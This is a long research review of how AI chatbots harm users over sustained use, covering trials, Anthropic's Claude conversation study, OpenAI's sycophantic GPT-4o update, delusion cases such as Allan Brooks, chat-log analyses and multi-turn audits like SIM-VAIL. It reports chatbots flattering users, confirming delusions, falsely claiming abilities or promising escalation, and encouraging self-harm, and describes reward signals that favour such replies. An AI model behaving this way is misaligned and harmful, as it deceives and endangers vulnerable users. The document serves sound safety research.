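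People's reports don't always match what they do. In the follow-up survey by Zhao and colleagues, those who had gone without AI for two weeks reported using it less than the comparison group did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the rate at which users disclosed personal details rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but these users did not report disclosing more.

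Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. Forty-four per cent did so, but overall, participants were no more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking versions than to relationship-avoiding ones. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately warm versions, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. People who said goodbye were much sadder that the conversations had ended, so the choice seems to reflect attachment as well as politeness.

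A trial needs about 1,570 people per group to reliably detect an average difference as small as 0.10 standard deviations if researchers survey each person once, and fewer if they survey people repeatedly. Even a very large trial can miss rare harms. If a chatbot caused a serious crisis in one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,000 people would have about an 82 per cent chance of including no such case. Researchers also monitor participants. Kirk and colleagues gave people a button to report harm during every conversation, which made the trial safer but less like unsupervised use at night.

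Two of the trials checked whether a minority of people were more susceptible than average. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that flattery affected people with weaker social ties more. Guingrich and Graziano found that psychologically vulnerable people reported no greater social impact from Replika than others did, but only 31 of the Replika users were in that group. These checks make it less likely that a common, easily measured trait explains most of the effect, but they do not rule out rarer traits or a combination of circumstances that no survey covered.

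The hardest limit to overcome is how long a trial can last. One of the longer trials, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), followed users of a student well-being app for six weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year, and only 37 per cent replied. A year-long trial would also need a comparison group that avoided AI throughout, while schools, employers and search engines keep adding it. Zhao and colleagues expect that, as fewer people remain who have never used AI, researchers will increasingly have to study its effects by taking it away from people who use it.

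## Usage records, incidents and case reports from deployed assistants

Records from deployed assistants can reveal harms that are too rare or too slow for a trial to catch. Companies hold logs of millions of conversations, and some users have donated transcripts that cover months. But people weren't randomly assigned to use an assistant, so these records can't show how the same people would have fared without one.

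### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways a conversation could undermine a user's judgement. In reality distortion, it could leave her with false beliefs, for example because Claude agrees that her neighbours are spying on her. In value judgement distortion, she lets Claude settle moral questions, such as whether her partner is a bad person. In action distortion, she lets Claude make personal decisions, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

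To protect users' privacy, models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Failing to correct a minor error counted as mild reality distortion, and confirming a delusion or inventing information counted as severe.

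A transcript rarely shows what the user later believes or does, so the ratings measure only the potential for distortion. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study and shows how moderate and severe cases usually developed within a conversation.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Usual course |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | Escalates |
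| Value judgement | 1 in 2,100 conversations | Stays level |
| Action | 1 in 6,000 conversations | Stays level |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind of distortion. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

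These rates are per conversation, and the share of people affected depends on how cases are spread among users. If severe reality distortion were equally likely in every conversation, someone who has 300 conversations a year would have about a 20 per cent chance of at least one case in that year. If it mostly recurs among the same few users, far fewer people are at risk, but each of them experiences it repeatedly.

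The severe rates are also less certain than they look. Opus 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so confusing the two levels could change the severe rate substantially.

Severe reality distortion usually breaks a rule as simple as "say nothing false". In some conversations, Claude told users who feared persecution that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". Action distortion is a better example of harm from acceptable outputs, because a break-up message that the user asked for can be polite and accurate. About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that someone had acted on Claude's help in a way that went against their own values. Some users regretted a message as soon as they had sent it, which is a harm but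 not a feedback loop. The study's strongest signs of a loop come from reality distortion, where the violations are also plainest. Users in those conversations typically sought confirmation, got it and built a more elaborate belief on it.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got higher ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, but stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Training a model on these ratings would therefore reward some of the replies that mislead people most.

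Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues do not know whether the models caused the rise. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters, or different users may have started giving ratings. Better models could also raise the share by making fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are distorting and 500 contain complaints about simple errors. If the complaints fall to 250, the share of distorting conversations rises from 2 to 2.7 per cent, though there are still 20 of them.

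Anthropic was studying its own product with its own models as raters, and outsiders cannot repeat the work because the conversations are private. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted in an article from Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish what reflects well on them. Some of these findings, including the high approval and the rise over time, do not flatter Anthropic. The low rates of severe cases most need an outside check. Anthropic also acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that emerge over time.

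### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which users' approval helped change a model. It released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

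During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more replies that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes, including some to memory, had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

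Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test before launch measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users who liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

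The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to training. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its advice is good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

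Checks on single outputs would probably have caught many of the worst sycophantic replies in this incident if they had used questions designed to tempt the model into flattery. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so these replies broke an existing rule that nobody was testing. A slight tendency to agree is harder to see in any one reply, which may be why the experts could only report a feeling. OpenAI published no figures on how much the model changed or how many users it harmed.

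Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models earlier. These measures mainly improve checks on a model's current behaviour. In its earlier post, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which is more relevant to slow effects. But satisfaction can also be misleading, since the Claude users who acted on false beliefs still approved of the conversation.

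### Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres

Harmful flattery continued after the rollback. On 6 May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks he talked with it for 300 hours and came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. The New York Times analysed his transcript, and DT Next carries its article under the title *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

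ChatGPT's first replies to Brooks were straightforward and accurate. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thought the turning point came when ChatGPT called one of his remarks "incredibly insightful". Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher, found the transcript itself "never that disturbing", although the psychological harm was clear.

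Many of the replies would pass a check for false statements. When Brooks, who had not finished high school, doubted himself, ChatGPT listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, such as Leonardo da Vinci. Other replies falsely stated that ChatGPT had cracked encryption, after its programs had made little progress, and that it could work while Brooks slept. Adler later read all the chats, Fortune (2025) reported. One exchange that troubled him was Brooks's attempt to report the problem. According to Futurism, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. A working rule against false claims about its own abilities would have stopped several steps in this case.

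Brooks stopped believing the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true close to zero. This fits the Bayesian model of spiralling, in which evidence from outside the conversation can correct a user's false belief. The newspaper then gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from the ChatGPT conversation and asked each for the next reply. Both endorsed the supposed breakthrough, much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started.

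Gemini rejected the theory when it was presented in a new conversation but supported it when continuing the existing conversation from partway through. This comparison is informal because it covers one man's chats, and the newspaper may have used a different version of Gemini than he did. Still, it suggests that a model can pass a test of fresh questions and fail after fewer than 20 messages of misleading context.

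Experts disagree about whether Brooks was psychotic. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The psychiatrist also considered his cannabis use significant, though Brooks denies that it played a role. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was investing in better model behaviour. It also announced reminders to take breaks in long sessions, a rule that depends on the state of the session.

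In May 2025, Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice, began discussing with it whether reality is a simulation. The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) opens with his statement that ChatGPT distorted his sense of reality and almost killed him. Gruber (2025) objected that there was plenty of evidence the answers fed his delusions, but none that they caused them.

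Gruber is right that a single case is limited evidence. Torres's earlier use of the assistant without incident does not show that it started his delusion, because his thinking may already have been changing when he raised the new subject. But an assistant that did not start a delusion can still do harm if its answers prolong the delusion or make its consequences worse for the person.

### What the chat logs contain

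In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They defined 28 features that a message might have and used a Google model to label every message. The model's labels agreed with the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time.

The logs contain many plain violations. The chatbot implied that it was sentient in 21 per cent of its messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. It also encouraged some users who wrote about violence towards others, though the paper gives the rate as 33 per cent in a chart and 17 per cent in the text. A reviewer could have caught any of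 these replies by reading it with the message before it.

Other common replies break no obvious rule. In 36 per cent of its messages, the chatbot summarised what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. Moore and colleagues describe how it would then tell users that they were unique and that their ideas had grand implications. But they studied only logs that showed signs of delusion. If chatbots summarise just as often in long conversations that end well, the summaries may have nothing to do with the harm.

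After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to express romantic interest.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the same 19 people's logs to study how users and chatbots influenced each other. Its statistical model predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion, based on the delusional messages before it. The effect of each earlier message has an initial strength and fades over the following turns.

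| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Turns until half has faded |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 |

A strength of 1.25 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 3.5. Users had by far the strongest immediate effect, but it faded fastest. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 29 per cent of their messages, often before the previous one's effect had faded, so the effects accumulated. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four. This resembles the loop in which an agent kept rewriting its own social media posts. A test that shows the model one message without the history would not measure this influence.

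Mehta and colleagues' model fitted the logs much less well when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot's messages therefore help to predict what the user will write next, even after taking the user's own earlier messages into account. This is evidence of a loop, but it does not prove that the chatbot's messages influence what the user writes. If a user is sleeping badly and becoming agitated, for example, the chatbot might respond to her tone and voice a delusion just before she would have voiced it anyway. The labelling method could also exaggerate the link. The labelling model read the three previous messages along with each one it labelled, so a delusional reply may have made the user's next message look delusional too.

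These logs give the most detailed evidence of a loop between a chatbot and its users, but they are poor evidence that harmless outputs can cause severe delusions, because too many of the outputs were harmful by themselves. The logs also show that rules failed more often in some long conversations than you would expect from a model's answers to isolated questions.

### Collections of cases and lawsuits

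Some of the 19 people came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The group also collected the reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), so the two collections may include some of the same people.

Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports, about half from users and half from people who knew them. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. More than half of all reports mentioned social isolation, and four relatives or friends reported a death by suicide. In the 64 reports that included length of use, the median was 12 months, far longer than any of the trials lasted.

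The reports cannot show how common such cases are. People who were not harmed had no reason to fill in the form, and many of those who were have probably never heard of it. News coverage can also lead more people to come forward, so the number of reports can rise even if the number of cases stays the same. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man called James, who was convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot until he read an article about Brooks and recognised himself. The article mentioned a support group that Brooks had helped to found, and James joined it.

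Most of the harms with a known date began between April and September 2025. The GPT-4o update fell in that period, but OpenAI withdrew it within days, so it can't directly explain cases that began months later. Growing chatbot use could also produce this concentration of cases. The reports don't show whether isolation or heavy use came first. A third of the people had a previous mental illness, and companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, so some may have been lonely before they began using one.

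Clinicians also had only short descriptions to work from. Before resolving their differences, pairs of raters agreed in 71 per cent of reports on whether delusions were present. The form collected an account of what had happened rather than the transcript, so no one could check the chatbots' replies against a rule.

Lawsuits may eventually make more transcripts public, but their claims are allegations until a court has tested them. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT validated everything he said and gave him instructions. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit quotes selected parts of the chats that need more context, and that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

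Both accounts could be true. If ChatGPT gave instructions, it broke a rule that a reviewer could check by reading a single reply. If OpenAI's count is correct, many other replies followed such rules. But when someone has already had dozens of referrals and is still in crisis, one more may not be enough, even if it would be the right reply to a stranger. Moore and colleagues raise the same concern about their participants, many of whom went through repeated crises, and suggest that trained responders could join some chats.

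In another case, Jacob Irwin alleges that ChatGPT's praise for his theory of faster-than-light travel contributed to a psychotic episode. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*, describes his lawsuit as one of seven filed against OpenAI in the same week. ChatGPT allegedly called the theory one of the most robust ever proposed. A physicist who saw only that reply could have rejected it, but a reviewer without that expertise might have taken it for encouragement.

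### A year with Character.AI

Surveys can reach ordinary users as well as people who report harm. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered again, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots.

People who used the service more intensively at first were more likely to still be using it a year later. They also tended to use it more for companionship and to tell it more about themselves. Those who started out mainly seeking companionship later used it more intensively. An amplifying loop would produce this pattern, but so would a stable trait, such as shyness, that leads the same people to rely on chatbots in both years.

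At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Through this reduced contact, intensity of use one standard deviation higher was associated with well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower. The links for companionship use and for telling the chatbot personal things were about the same size.

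The study lasted a year but measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with well-being, so it can't establish which changed first. Unhappy people may withdraw from their friends and turn to a chatbot, which would reverse the proposed order. The randomised trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks is stronger evidence that chatbots displace some human contact, though most of its participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

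Intensive users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to answer the second survey. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but adjustment cannot replace the missing follow-up data from the 743 people who left. Most of the original sample had become inactive on the recruitment site, which suggests that many left for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

The researchers argue that companionship can carry risks even when the individual exchanges are harmless. Their results are compatible with that, but they collected no transcripts, so some participants may have had a year of friendly conversation while others received replies that any reviewer would have rejected.

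## How to test for harm that no single output shows

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 replies at random from a month of its assistant's conversations, and reviewers find none that breaks a rule. If a share p of all replies broke a rule, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5 per cent when p is about 0.03 per cent, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower than that. (A quick way to get the figure is to divide 3 by the sample size.)

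This result is strong for individual replies but weaker for heavy users. At a rate of 0.03 per cent, someone who gets 5,000 replies a year would still see one or two violations. The figure also assumes that reviewers recognise every violation and that the sample comes from real use, so a clean score on test questions that researchers wrote doesn't support the same estimate. The sample also doesn't measure a user's state after a year, because the 10,000 replies may have gone to 10,000 different people.

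### Tests of outputs and tests of trajectories

Li and colleagues call it "trajectory neglect" when safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They warn that failing to find an unacceptable reply doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. This also applies to multi-turn tests if the evaluator labels only the last answer. Gradual harms are easy to neglect because there is no single event to copy and inspect, they have several possible causes, and the evaluator has to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period.

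Text alone also can't show an effect on a person. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that finding manipulative language in a reply does not show that it changed anyone's decision. They recommend experiments that link a model's behaviour to its effects on people. Once an experiment has shown this link, developers can screen for the behaviour with a simple test of outputs.

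Output tests that anyone can rerun in an afternoon also make it easy to see whether models are improving. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models for behaviour such as flattery, claims to have feelings and attempts to prolong a conversation. It used 969 opening messages, all taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. xAI's Grok 3 had the highest violation rate, 67.3 per cent, and its successor Grok 4.7, 19 months later, had the lowest, 13.8 per cent.

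The team also tested the models on 229 conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply had no violations but a later one did. Violation rates were higher than on opening messages, but the differences between models were much the same. Testing on opening messages was therefore a fair guide to how the models would compare on these behaviours in longer conversations. But the longest of these conversations had five turns, and the benchmark leaves out requirements about long-term use, such as supporting users' time limits.

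Acute dangers must still be checked for in each reply. Instructions for suicide are dangerous whatever came before them, and a year-long study would detect them far too late. Li and colleagues also suggest matching the evidence required to the product, so that a tool for one isolated task needs less testing than a personal adviser.

### Scripted conversations

The easiest way to test a model over a longer conversation is to write the user's messages in advance and feed them to the model one at a time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes psychosis-bench, a set of 12-turn scenarios that move towards delusional or harmful ideas. A second model scores each reply for whether it confirms the delusion, helps with something harmful or points the user to support. Plotted by turn, the scores show when a model starts to go along with these ideas.

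Developers have published similar tests. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI reported in October 2025 on conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, while the October version held steady. In December 2025 Anthropic reported results from conversations that were apparently 15 turns long, but gave only an overall rate, which can hide a decline towards the end.

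A scripted user sends the same messages whatever the model replies. The script escalates at turn four even if a good answer at turn three would have calmed a real person. Such a test measures whether a model holds firm under pressure, but it can't reveal a feedback loop, in which the model's replies affect what the user does next. Developers may also train on published scripts until the scores mean little. And tests of 12 or even 40 turns are short compared with harmful spirals, which often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

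These tests are worth running because models break rules more often later in a conversation. But the tests still check whether individual replies break a rule, so a truthful, kind answer to the cancer survivor's question about a pain would pass at turn 40 as easily as at turn 1.

### The SIM-VAIL audit

An AI model can also play the user and react to each reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that used this method on nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. The framework is called SIM-VAIL, for simulated "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which replies that seem supportive reinforce the problem that makes a user vulnerable.

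Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan or coming to rely on the chatbot. Its instructions were to draw out a harmful reply without openly asking for anything forbidden. Each conversation ended when Sonnet judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. The audit ran three conversations for every pairing of user and chatbot, for a total of 810 conversations and 6,329 turns. Claude models then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 mental-health risks.

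The main score was for "concerning behaviour". It was highest with simulated psychosis and mania and lowest with OCD. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims drew much less of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the worst. Since a Claude model had played the user and others had judged the replies, the team repeated the audit of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except at xAI. (Grok's later success on EUDAIMONIA concerns a newer model and a different list of behaviours, so the two results don't conflict.)

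Concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on. The rise was steepest in mania and psychosis, and it came earlier when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or to glorify their condition. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns. Some stayed at low risk, some got worse gradually, some got worse after the first turn and stayed bad, and some got worse and then recovered. Scoring only the last reply would not distinguish a conversation that had recovered from one that had stayed at low risk.

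The turn-by-turn judge saw only the user's latest message and the reply to it, so the rising scores mean that later replies were worse on their own. A reviewer who read only the eighth exchange could often have objected to the reply. The average of these separate scores also closely tracked the judge's score for the whole conversation, with a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that few conversations looked bad as a whole when every exchange looked fine. The audit is therefore strong evidence for testing late replies as well as early ones, but weaker evidence that harmless replies add up to harm.

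In the article's published *Peer Review File*, a referee raised the related objection that escalation doesn't prove a loop, because a chatbot might get worse over time however the user responded. The team then ran two experiments on 482 conversations, starting from the first reply that scored 7 or more. In one, they rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, and the chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. In the other, they rewrote the chatbot's reply. Its next reply scored about 0.7 points lower than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the gap was still about 0.4 points five turns later.

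The chatbots clearly respond to the user, and one safer reply has effects that last for several turns. It is much less clear how far the user responds to the chatbot. After a safer reply, the simulated user pushed only slightly less hard, but it had instructions to keep pushing. The effect may last partly because the chatbot reads its own safer reply in the conversation. This would fit the chat logs, where a chatbot's earlier messages had the largest overall influence on its later ones.

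The low scores for OCD and for users who sought reassurance seem surprising given the case of the cancer survivor. The chatbots may have handled these requests well, but reassurance does harm through repetition over days, and the audit couldn't include that because each conversation started afresh and ended after ten turns. The chatbots also ran without the memory and other features of the consumer apps. The team describes the audit as covering a short horizon.

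The same method can compare remedies. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran nine synthetic personas through 12-turn conversations. Regular reminders to stay grounded lowered the chatbot's endorsement of unsupported beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. A single instruction at the start did about as well, though nine personas are too few to detect a small difference between the two.

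### Whether simulated users react like people

Twenty-seven doctors rated exchanges from the SIM-VAIL audit, and in 80 per cent of their ratings they judged the user's message broadly plausible or genuine. But a test for feedback needs plausible reactions to the AI's replies, which are harder to get than plausible individual messages.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5 per cent of challenges and 8.2 per cent of endorsements. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's next message instead, it pushed back 27.1 per cent of the time in both cases. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were closer to real users in how much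 a challenge affected pushback, but they pushed back about twice as often.

Such errors could bias a test for spirals in either direction. A simulated user who corrects her own false beliefs would make a delusional loop look weaker than it is, while one who is instructed to keep pushing, as in SIM-VAIL, would probably make it look stronger.

Simulated customers have different faults. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 AI models bring the same 165 requests to a customer-service agent. The models were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely showed frustration, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The best model scored 76.0 on an index of similarity to human users, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were measured against one another. *Measuring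 and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators, tested on coding and writing tasks, missed some behaviors of real users and added behaviors that real users don't show.

Simulations do better at ranking AI systems. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people to talk to four models, then had GPT-4o play each person in an identical experiment. The simulated users ranked the models in roughly the same order as the people did, but they were poor at predicting any one person's judgement, and their conversations developed differently over several turns. A developer could therefore use simulated users to choose which of two versions to examine first, but not to estimate how strong a feedback loop is.

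Making the simulated users more lifelike may not fix this. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models predict how 59,508 people in 62 countries would answer questions on climate change after reading different messages. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were 1.07 times as large as those of standard statistical methods, but their errors in estimating the effect of a message were 2.1 times as large. When the researchers chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the estimates of the effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

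Agreement between models is also little evidence that they are right, because, as *Wrong Together* (2026) notes, they may share an error. Ratings from two SIM-VAIL judges built on models from different companies had a correlation of 0.91. The doctors are a better check. Their ratings of the replies had a correlation of 0.49 with the automated judge's, and ratings from two doctors on the same replies had a correlation of only 0.41.

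### Following users in the logs

Real conversations avoid the problem of fake reactions. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with another who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The text may be much the same, but the weekly pattern may point to a more serious risk, and a tester needs a dated record for each user to tell the two apart.

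With such a record, a developer could count how often a user rewords a question she has already asked, and check whether the count rises from month to month. A year of logs would let the developer distinguish the users in the worked example of daily use, who looked alike after ten conversations.

Logs can't show why someone uses an assistant more, since a frightening diagnosis could also be the cause. They also miss what people do elsewhere. A user who disappears from the records may have recovered, switched to another company's assistant or gone into hospital. What people write is also an unreliable guide to their state of mind. Morrin and colleagues observe that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

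Surveys can fill some of these gaps. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research that linked millions of ChatGPT conversations to repeated surveys of the same users. Morrin and colleagues would go further and ask patients for consent to link their transcripts to health records. Those records would show hospital admissions and medication changes, and would let researchers estimate how common such cases are.

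### Keeping some users on an older version

A developer can learn about causes from its own logs if it withholds a release from a random group of users. For example, it could keep a random 1 per cent of users on the old version for a year and compare them with a random 1 per cent on the new one. A steadily widening gap in use would point to an amplifying loop, as it would in a trial that lets people use a chatbot freely.

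The developer can then move everyone to the same version. Any remaining difference must come from the users or from what the system has learned about them. In a smaller-scale example, the extra late-night use on the Chinese video platform continued after its bedtime reminders ended.

Like the trials that compared chatbots only with one another, this design cannot detect dependence that both versions cause equally. It also misses effects that spread from one user to another. Users who dislike the old version may leave, and a developer could hardly justify keeping anyone on it once the new one had proved safer.

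### How many people a trial needs

Randomised trials with volunteers can include a group that uses no AI and can measure things that logs don't contain, such as loneliness or how well people perform a task without help. Apart from dropout and short duration, the main obstacle is that detecting a rare harm requires many participants.

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. On a normal curve, these choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two group averages, the number of people in each group must be about

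n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

To tell a harm rate of p₁ from a rate of p₂, it must be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| Difference to detect | People in each group |
|---|---|
| Average difference of d = 0.5 | 63 |
| Average difference of d = 0.2 | 390 |
| Harm rate of 2% against 1% | 2,300 |
| Harm rate of 0.2% against 0.1% | 23,500 |
| Harm rate of 0.02% against 0.01% | 235,000 |

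Each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, the trial has to be about ten times larger. On a service with 100 million users, a rise in the rate of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent would mean 100,000 more people harmed. A trial would need 47,000 participants in total to detect that rise. Paying each of them $110, as the trial of Replika did, would cost over $5 million, not counting the extra participants needed to replace those who drop out.

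Holding back a release from some users costs far less per person. With 100 million users, 1 per cent is a million people, and comparing two groups of that size could reveal a rise in harm from 0.1 per cent to about 0.113 per cent. But the harm has to appear in the company's records, which show longer sessions but not hospital admissions.

### Early measures that stand in for later outcomes

A company that releases a new model every few months won't want to wait a year for test results, so it may be tempted to use a proxy, an early measure that seems to predict the later outcome. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers end up training on users' immediate approval. Ratings are plentiful and arrive at once, while regret or progress towards a goal appears weeks later, is learned of only if someone asks, and is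 hard to trace to a particular reply.

An invented example shows how a good proxy can fail. Suppose an assistant's replies affect users in two ways:

satisfaction today = 2 × help + 3 × flattery

benefit after a year = 2 × help − flattery

If all past versions differed only in how much they helped, satisfaction and benefit rose together, point for point, and satisfaction looked like a perfect proxy for benefit. If the next version raises flattery by 2 and leaves help unchanged, satisfaction rises by 6 and the benefit after a year falls by 2.

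The proxy failed because the new version raised satisfaction in a way that earlier versions had not. A strong correlation in old data can't rule this out. A developer can trust a proxy only after measuring both the early and later results of several past changes of the same kind. Even then, training a model to score well on the proxy tends to produce new ways of raising the score. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o had done well on an early measure of this kind.

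Economides, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation*, recommend using expert ratings and AI judges to estimate the quality of an interaction before release, when data on real users may not exist. They add that data on users' outcomes remain essential for validation. A bad result on these early measures is a good reason to stop a release, but the measures don't establish that a year of use is safe.

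### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty to assess cumulative effects. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include serious harm to physical and mental well-being, and the assessment must consider how recommender systems contribute. Other articles require yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so a platform can meet the duty without a long-run experiment. An assistant falls under Article 34 only if it counts as a platform or search engine of that size.

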